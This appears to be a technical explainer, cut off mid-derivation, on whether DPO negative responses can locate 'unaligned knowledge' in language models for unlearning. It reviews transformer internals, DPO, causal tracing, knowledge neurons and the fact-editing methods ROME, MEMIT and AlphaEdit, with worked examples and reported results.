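# Locating unaligned knowledge in language models with negative responses and removing it by unlearning

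## What negative responses are and what they are said to locate

A negative response is an answer to a prompt that a large language model (LLM) should stop giving because it is worse than another answer, wrong, or harmful. Developers collect such answers alongside better ones, called positive responses, and train models to prefer the better ones. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) see a second use for negative responses, writing in *Not Everything is All You Need* that they "can locate unaligned knowledge stored in LLMs". Unaligned knowledge here means whatever in a model's parameters makes it produce the bad answers. If negative responses do locate it, developers could aim training at those parameters and remove the knowledge with little harm to the rest of the model. This kind of removal is called unlearning.

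### From a prompt to token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation step by step. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has a compact formula for it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, then

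$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}.$$

The attention part moves information between positions. An attention head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, and turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix, sums them in proportion to their shares, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Attention is how the word "tickets" in the first line of a question can affect the answer several lines later.

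The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of hidden units, or neurons. Neuron $i$ multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by its input weights, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function $g$, and uses the resulting activation to scale its output weights:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_i)\, w^{\text{out}}_i.$$

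One common reading treats an MLP neuron as a memory. The input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output weights are the value that the neuron adds when the pattern is present. A neuron that activates strongly on mentions of the Eiffel Tower might add a vector that makes "Paris" more likely. This reading is why so much work on locating knowledge starts with MLP layers. It remains partly an assumption. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the limitations of its experiments, which leave out attention.

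After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 0.73 and 0.27. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

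### Weights and gradients

A weight is one trainable number in any of these matrices, and a 7B model has about seven billion of them. A neuron involves all the weights that lead into and out of it, which number in the thousands. Researchers do not use the two words consistently. Chen and colleagues call each trainable value a "neuron", so their "10% of neurons" means 10% of the weights.

Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as its developers want. A simple one is $-\log P(y \mid x)$, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Each training step computes the gradient for every weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction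 that lowers the loss.

We can also use the gradient to estimate, with little compute, the effect of removing a weight. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-w$ times its gradient. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025) uses the size of this product as an importance score, which estimates how much a weight matters for a given set of responses.

A large gradient shows only that the answer is sensitive to a weight. The answer can also be sensitive to weights that handle grammar or output format and hold nothing specific to the topic. The gradient of the simple loss above also shrinks towards zero as the probability of the response approaches one, so when a model gives a wrong answer with a probability close to one, the gradient provides almost no information about where the answer comes from. Ferrando and colleagues mention a related problem, saturation,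 for methods that use gradients to find the important words in a prompt.

### Preference data and DPO

Each item in preference data has a prompt $x$, a positive response $y^+$ and a negative response $y^-$. Chen and colleagues give an example from a question-answering dataset. John needs to go across the country, so he orders tickets online and gets into his car. Where might he be going? The options include a train station and a race track. In the positive response, the answer is the train station because John ordered train tickets. Before preference training, their model picked the race track, with the explanation that people can reach race tracks by car.

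In a harmful case, someone might ask how to get into a neighbour's email account without permission. The negative response gives working steps, while the positive response declines and perhaps explains how to recover one's own account.

People often assign the labels by comparing two of a model's answers and choosing one. When a dataset has only a single human answer, Chen and colleagues label it positive and their model's own output negative. The label then depends on who wrote the answer, so a negative response may be one in which nobody has found a fault.

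The standard way to train on such triples without reinforcement learning is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. In words, DPO rewards the model for making the positive response more likely and the negative response less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. The copy is the reference model. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference model. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ then gives how much more or less likely training has made a response $y$, and the loss for one triple is

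$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y^+) - \log \rho(y^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds training back.

The formula comes from an older two-stage method, in which developers first fit a reward model that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known best solution to the second stage, in which $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a common model of human choice, the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. The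 prompt term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the DPO loss, so no separate reward model is necessary.

At the start of training, both ratios equal one and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the positive response and halving that of the negative one lowers the loss to about 0.626. Cutting the probability of the negative response to a quarter while leaving that of the positive one unchanged has the same effect, because the loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios.

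The gradient matters most for questions of location. For each triple, DPO moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x),$$

with a larger step where the model ranks the two responses the wrong way round. So the change in any one weight mixes the pull of the positive response with the push from the negative one. If the two responses open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel, and the signal comes only from the point where the texts diverge. What DPO singles out are weights that separate two answers, which may or may not be weights that hold the content of the bad one.

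### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the textbook version, in which developers divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one trained only on the retain set. Training that comparison model is too expensive for large models, so the working goal is looser. The model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should keep everything else. This goal also distinguishes unlearning from model editing, which replaces a piece of knowledge with a new one chosen in advance.

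Much of the work on unlearning in language models defines the task by the model's behaviour. In *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), the forget set is a list of prompts with undesirable outputs, and the retain set is a list of prompts with acceptable ones. A good method moves the model well away from the undesirable outputs, even when someone rephrases the prompt, leaves the acceptable outputs largely unchanged, and takes far less compute than retraining. According to *CLUE* (2025), the responses in a forget set are typically harmful or sensitive.

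Negative responses fit the behavioural definition of unlearning but do not fit the textbook one well. The argument about John and the race track probably appears in no training document. The model generated it from patterns learned across many texts, so there is no passage to delete and no obvious retrained model to compare with. Anyone unlearning a negative response therefore has to decide what counts as removing it.

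### Three meanings of "locate"

The sentence from Chen and colleagues comes from a comparison of ways to choose which weights to train, and they go on to say that positive responses are just as necessary for the choice. "Locate" is still ambiguous. It could mean finding the parameters in which training stored the knowledge, the weights whose removal stops the behaviour, or the parameters whose training gives the most forgetting for the least damage.

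A toy model with three weights shows how much these can differ. It outputs "race track" as John's destination when $a \times b + c$ is greater than zero, and "train station" otherwise. Training on texts about cross-country racing raised $a$ from 0 to 2. The weight $b = 1$, which was already present before this training, passes the association on to the output. The weight $c = -1$ is the effect of the word "tickets", which counts against the race track. The total is $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, so the model wrongly outputs "race track".

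The storage location is $a$ alone. The causally needed weights are $a$ and $b$, because setting either to zero brings the total to $-1$ and corrects the answer, while setting $c$ to zero only raises the total to 2. If $a$ and $b$ also produce correct answers to many questions about racing, whereas $c$ matters only when a question mentions tickets, then the best place to update is $c$. Lowering it to $-3$ fixes John's case without affecting the other questions, although training never stored the mistake there. The gradient of the total is largest for $b$, which is neither the storage location nor the best place to update. Because $a$ still equals 2 after the repair, any later training that lifts $c$ above $-2$ brings back the race track answer.

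Real models show similar gaps. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied short factual prompts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They measured which layers carry a fact while the model processes the prompt, and found that this has almost no bearing on which layer is best to edit to change the fact. As a possible explanation, they write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

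Lee and colleagues controlled where models stored new facts by letting only a random tenth of the MLP output vectors change during training. They then applied unlearning either to those vectors or to a different random tenth, and the balance of forgetting and retention was about the same in both cases.

Even given that result, the storage location may matter, depending on what one counts as forgetting. Boglioni and colleagues planted invented personal details in known weights and unlearned them by several methods. They then trained the models further on other personal data to see whether the details came back. For email addresses, updating only the weights that held the details led to the least leakage. For phone and driver's licence numbers, a method that did not use the location prevented leakage equally well. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a reason why location could matter. If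 an edit blocks only the route by which a fact reaches the output, an adversary may find another route. Someone who expects an attack can therefore reasonably choose to update different weights than someone who cares only about ordinary use.

### Mistakes and harmful content

The phrase "unaligned knowledge" covers two different kinds of thing, the wrong answer about John and the steps for breaking into an email account. The wrong answer need not rest on a false belief that one could remove. Chen and colleagues found that their model still chose the race track after DPO training, and they take this as a sign that unaligned knowledge survived. But this single case is equally consistent with the model having all the relevant facts and giving too little weight to the word "tickets".

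Harmful instructions, by contrast, are usually correct. They overlap with knowledge that a security engineer or a chemist needs, and some users will try hard to recover them after removal. The positive response to a harmful request also tends to be a refusal. Since DPO trains the model on the difference between the two responses, it may pick out weights that control whether the model refuses and leave the dangerous knowledge intact.

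Removal would be the wrong aim for some content. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers, so the fault lies in when the model uses this knowledge rather than in the knowledge itself.

Evidence about one kind of negative response may therefore not apply to the other. Chen and colleagues tested only 7B models, on question answering, mathematics and instruction following, and they state that they did not verify whether their method reduces harmful responses or hallucination. Their evidence for the claim concerns mistakes and helpfulness, while much of the interest in unlearning concerns harm.

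## How single facts are located and edited in transformers

Most of the assumptions behind methods for locating unaligned knowledge come from earlier work on facts. That work treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle), and looks for the parts of a model that supply the object when a prompt gives the subject and relation. These facts are an easy case because each has one short, easily checked answer. Even for them, the places where a model seems to store a fact have been poor predictors of where best to edit it.

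### MLP neurons as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether an MLP neuron can be read as a key and a value. They studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They sampled ten neurons per layer and collected the 25 sentence openings from the training data that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25, and found one or more for every neuron. Most patterns in the lower layers concerned the surface of the text. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text that ended in "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers were more about meaning, such as a neuron in layer 16 that responded to passages about television shows.

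Geva and colleagues examined the values by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the model's token scores. They then compared the top-scoring token with the word following the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, but almost never in the ten lower layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so the values do hold information about the next word.

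A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. So even if each neuron is a memory, the answer usually comes from a sum over hundreds of them, which makes it hard to delete a fact by deleting a few neurons.

Even so, researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into features people can interpret.

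### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in blanks, in a version with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___" and one neuron whose normal activation is $\bar a$. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when we force the activation to equal $a$. The neuron's attribution score is

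$$\text{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a)\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the gradient along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is $P(\bar a) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability falls when the neuron is switched off. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3. The gradient at the normal activation alone might be close to zero in this case because of the saturation problem, so integrating along the path gives a better estimate of the neuron's effect. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

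A neuron with a high score may only handle grammar or a word in the prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as several different prompts. For each prompt they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum, then retained only those shared by most of the prompts. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That average is little evidence of how compactly BERT stored facts, because they adjusted the sharing threshold until it fell between two and five.

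Their causal test is more informative. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2% in each case. The attribution score had therefore found neurons that affected the answer, but about 71% of the probability remained when they were set to zero, so other parts of the model must also have supported the answer.

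Different facts also shared some neurons. Two facts with the same relation had 1.23 neurons in common on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. So some of the neurons for Dublin probably related to capitals in general, and changing them could damage the model's knowledge of other capitals.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) followed a fact through the model's whole computation, whereas the knowledge neurons method starts from single units. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, measures how much each hidden state (the vector at one token position after one layer) contributes to the right answer.

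The method takes three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors, so the model can no longer identify the building and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The third run uses the same noisy subject, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one position and one layer with its saved clean copy. Everything after that point runs as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state must carry information about the fact.

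Write $P$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*$ for the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ for the run with state $h$ restored. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

For one Space Needle prompt, Hase and colleagues report that the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the run with noise. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the total effect.

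Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Some of the hidden states with the strongest effects were in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the prediction is read from there. Another strong site was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

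In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state but held the MLP outputs at the same position fixed at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. So the clean information in the low layers helped only if middle MLP layers could process it. They concluded that these middle layers recall properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

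Tracing does not exactly match any of the three meanings of "locate". It shows which activations can restore an answer after noise is added to the subject, not which weights store the fact or which states the model needs in a normal run. It is also coarse, because researchers tracing MLP layers usually restore five or ten adjacent layers at a time. A peak therefore marks a region of the model rather than a single layer.

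### ROME: rewriting one fact

If a middle MLP layer holds a fact, changing one matrix there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues based an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this idea. ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $Wk$. The key is the pattern of activations over all the layer's neurons, whereas in the view of Geva and colleagues, each neuron has its own key.

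Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles, and those of $V$ the values it should return. ROME assumes that training chose $W$ to make the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$ as small as possible, which implies $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. An edit should make the new matrix $\hat W$ return exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, while keeping the error on the old keys as small as it can. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the exact condition, gives

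$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtract the equation for $W$ and write $C = KK^\top$, which is known as the key covariance. Then $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and so

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Requiring $\hat W k_* = v_*$ gives the expression for $\Lambda$. The change to $W$ is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which is why it is called "rank one". Nobody has the full list of keys in $K$, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

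A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and suppose that the key $(1,0)$ should now return $(0,1)$. Then $\Lambda = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited key returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$ because it has no overlap with the edited key. But the mixed key $(1,1)$, which used to return $(1,1)$, now returns $(0,2)$. Any key that points partly in the edited key's direction gets part of the change, and related subjects are likely to have such keys.

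The covariance determines how the edit's error is distributed over the existing keys. Suppose the layer's existing keys are $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, once each, so that $C = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$. The formula then gives $\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$. The edit still works exactly, and $(1,1)$ now returns $(0.5, 1.5)$, which is closer to its original output, but $(0,1)$ now returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of its original output. The total squared error on the two old keys falls from 2 to 1, but both keys now have some error.

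To edit a real model, ROME first has to find $k_*$ and $v_*$. For the key, it runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name. For the value, it uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model predict the new object when placed at that position. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, so that changing the Space Needle's city does not stop the model from describing it as a tower. The search can find a vector that makes the rest of the network give the desired answer even if the layer did not hold the old fact, which limits what a successful edit can prove.

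Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they built. They made one edit at a time and measured how often the model then gave the new object a higher probability than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose from 22.2% to 100%, and it reached 96.4% for paraphrases of the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the model preferred the true object in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the fact just as reliably but lowered that figure to 40.4%. Editing through knowledge neurons succeeded in only 28.7% of cases, so changing neurons that affect how strongly a model expresses a fact was evidently not enough to replace it.

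After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text about him collaborating with the physician Joseph Lister. However, an edit works in only one direction. After an edit changes how the model completes "The Space Needle is in", a prompt about Seattle's landmarks still brings up the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and token positions. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, where they had found the early site with causal tracing. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how GPT stores facts.

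### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: rewriting thousands

ROME damages a model when used repeatedly. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, both methods try to store new facts while preserving old ones, but ROME insists that the new fact be exact, whereas MEMIT lets errors on new and old facts trade off against each other. With the new keys in $K_1$, the new values in $V_1$ and the shortfall $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the MEMIT update is

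$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

$C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys times a constant that sets how much they count. In the example with identity matrices, MEMIT would make the key $(1,0)$ return $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. A smaller constant would bring the result closer to the new value.

MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing suggested that MLP layers 3 to 8 all contribute to recall. MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new object. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every step hits its target, each layer contributes one sixth of the change.

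After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new object for 98.9% of the edited facts and 88.6% of paraphrases. For neighbouring facts, it preferred the true object in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5%. After 10,000 ROME edits, made one after another, all three figures were about 50%, which is what a model with no relevant knowledge would score, since each figure comes from comparing two probabilities. ROME did well with ten edits but began to fail at 32.

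MEMIT works less well when edits are added over time, as developers may need to do when they discover errors. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. The model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME, but its recall of neighbouring facts steadily worsened.

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), adds a step that should stop such damage. It estimates the keys $K_0$ of knowledge to preserve from 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, then looks for directions in which these keys have almost no component. In technical terms, it decomposes $K_0K_0^\top$ into eigenvectors and keeps the ones with eigenvalues below 0.01, as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. The matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ projects onto these directions, known as the null space. For exact zeros, $PK_0 = 0$, so any update of the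 form $\Delta P$ satisfies

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The preserved keys return what they always did, however large the update. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, the full update is

$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

The term with $K_p$ discourages changes to earlier edits, and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the update small.

If the key to preserve in the two-dimensional example is $(1,1)$, the only direction with no component along it is $(1,-1)$. An exact edit then turns $W$ into $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. The key $(1,0)$ returns $(0,1)$ as desired, and $(1,1)$ still returns $(1,1)$, but $(0,1)$, which ROME left intact, now returns $(1,0)$. The projection protects only the keys chosen for preservation. If both $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ were chosen, no direction would remain and no edit would be possible.

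Fang and colleagues report large gains from the projection. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. The score on neighbouring facts was 67.9%, above MEMIT's 51.6% but far below the unedited model's 89.5%, so the guarantee evidently did not extend to these facts. In GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6% on the edited facts, so the projection could add little on that measure.

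Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these success rates in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, then made further edits. The table gives the share of edits for which each model assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the original.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
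| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models were at chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but they cannot explain why GPT-J recovered, and the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation. Other abilities suffered too. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous, which is a concern for anyone hoping to make a model safer through many small edits.

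How well the method works also depends on the model's design. Its success rate was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B but stayed below 50% on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that a change to $W$ carries through in proportion. After 2,000 edits, models wrote incoherent text even when the success rates looked excellent. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

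All these methods need a fact with a clear subject and object. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues list spatial reasoning, mathematics and procedural knowledge among what their representation leaves out. John's race track answer comes from reasoning about a short story, and the steps for getting into someone's email account are procedural, so neither kind of negative response fits the subject-object format well.

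### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that the layers with the highest average tracing effect were roughly the layers where edits worked best on average. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, this match should also hold for individual facts. A fact that tracing locates in layer 17 should be easier to change in layer 17 than a fact it locates in layer 5.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. They then applied ROME to the same fact at nine different layers between the first and the last. As the measure of success, they took how far an edit raised the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the most it could have risen:

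$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that takes the new object from 0.02 to 0.98 scores about 0.98.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was $-0.13$, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that seemed to be stored there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

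Those numbers need careful interpretation because ROME succeeded at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the 94.7% may therefore reflect poor edits at the last layer, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested paraphrases, where edits succeeded less uniformly. There, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%, a small but real gain. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they measured location by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

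Replacing a fact may be the wrong task for tracing, which is about recovering the true answer, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact by making its true object less likely. Erasure is the closest of them to unlearning. With ROME, the layer alone explained 85.7% of the variance in how well erasure worked, and adding tracing raised this to 85.8%. The connection was strongest when they trained the model to produce the true object from a noisy subject, which copies the set-up of tracing, but even then tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They found the same pattern in 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which they tested separately in case most facts were too spread out for a fair test.

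Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit to one layer can override the others. This fits a 2022 guess by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues note a problem with their own explanation. Models break down when their layers are swapped, so the point at which information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

Tracing was still useful for other choices. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work best on average. The experiments undermine the inference that a layer should be edited because it carries the fact. Hase and colleagues limit this conclusion to short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, which were already small in 2023.

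### Replies and later evidence

*Mechanistic Unlearning* agrees that causal tracing is a poor guide, and says this is because the method scores parts of a model by their effect on the output. Such scoring favours the parts that turn a fact into an answer, but the parts that look the fact up may be elsewhere. To find the lookup parts for facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the hidden states after each layer, and selected the MLP layers over which the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only these layers to make the model associate some athletes with a different sport.

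The advantage appeared when they changed the format to a multiple-choice test, where models with edits to the lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models with edits elsewhere. When the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, though, most choices of location did about equally well. The study also tests unlearning. Its editing results suggest that Hase and colleagues showed that one way of locating facts fails, and that measuring success only on the original prompt can hide differences between locations.

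Two papers extend the comparison to other kinds of model, with mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already dropped. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits of spoken facts worked better at layers and word positions with higher tracing effects.

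For models that handle images as well as text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by causal tracing, and 96.0% when a separate module chose layers for each input. The differences were larger on a harder test of generalisation, where the scores were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3% respectively.

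These positive results contradict Hase and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The correlations for the diffusion models compare layers, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing may well identify a good region for editing facts in general and still be useless for choosing where to edit a particular one. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts, and the peak moved from layer 16 to layer 12 to layer 20, so the wording must at least partly determine the peak.

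Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise the more basic question of whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. Dai and colleagues, Meng and colleagues and many others checked their locations by editing the model there and observing that its behaviour changed as intended. Wang and Veitch adapted methods from alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location. In their test case, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as aligning the full model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. Likewise, if developers train only the weights that some score has singled out and the negative responses stop, they still need to try an equal number of random weights before concluding that the score found the right ones.

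## The original procedure: locate, forget, then learn

The claim that negative responses locate unaligned knowledge comes from Chen and colleagues' paper on ALLO, a training method designed to update fewer weights than ordinary preference training. ALLO first trains a throwaway copy of the model with DPO to find which weights change most. It then makes the original model forget parts of the negative responses by updating a small share of those weights, and finally trains a larger share with DPO. The premise is that DPO normally changes many weights that have little to do with the preferences, and that changing them does harm. In a preliminary experiment on question answering, training only the top tenth of the weights led to faster learning and better results than training all of them.

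### Scoring weights by how far they move

The copy, or reference model, goes through the preference data once, with every weight free to change. A weight's importance score is based on how far it has moved by the end. Let $w$ be its value before training, $w'$ its value afterwards, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $d_j$ the $j$-th triple of prompt, positive response and negative response. Plain gradient descent changes the weight by $-\alpha$ times the gradient at each step. Adding up the steps gives

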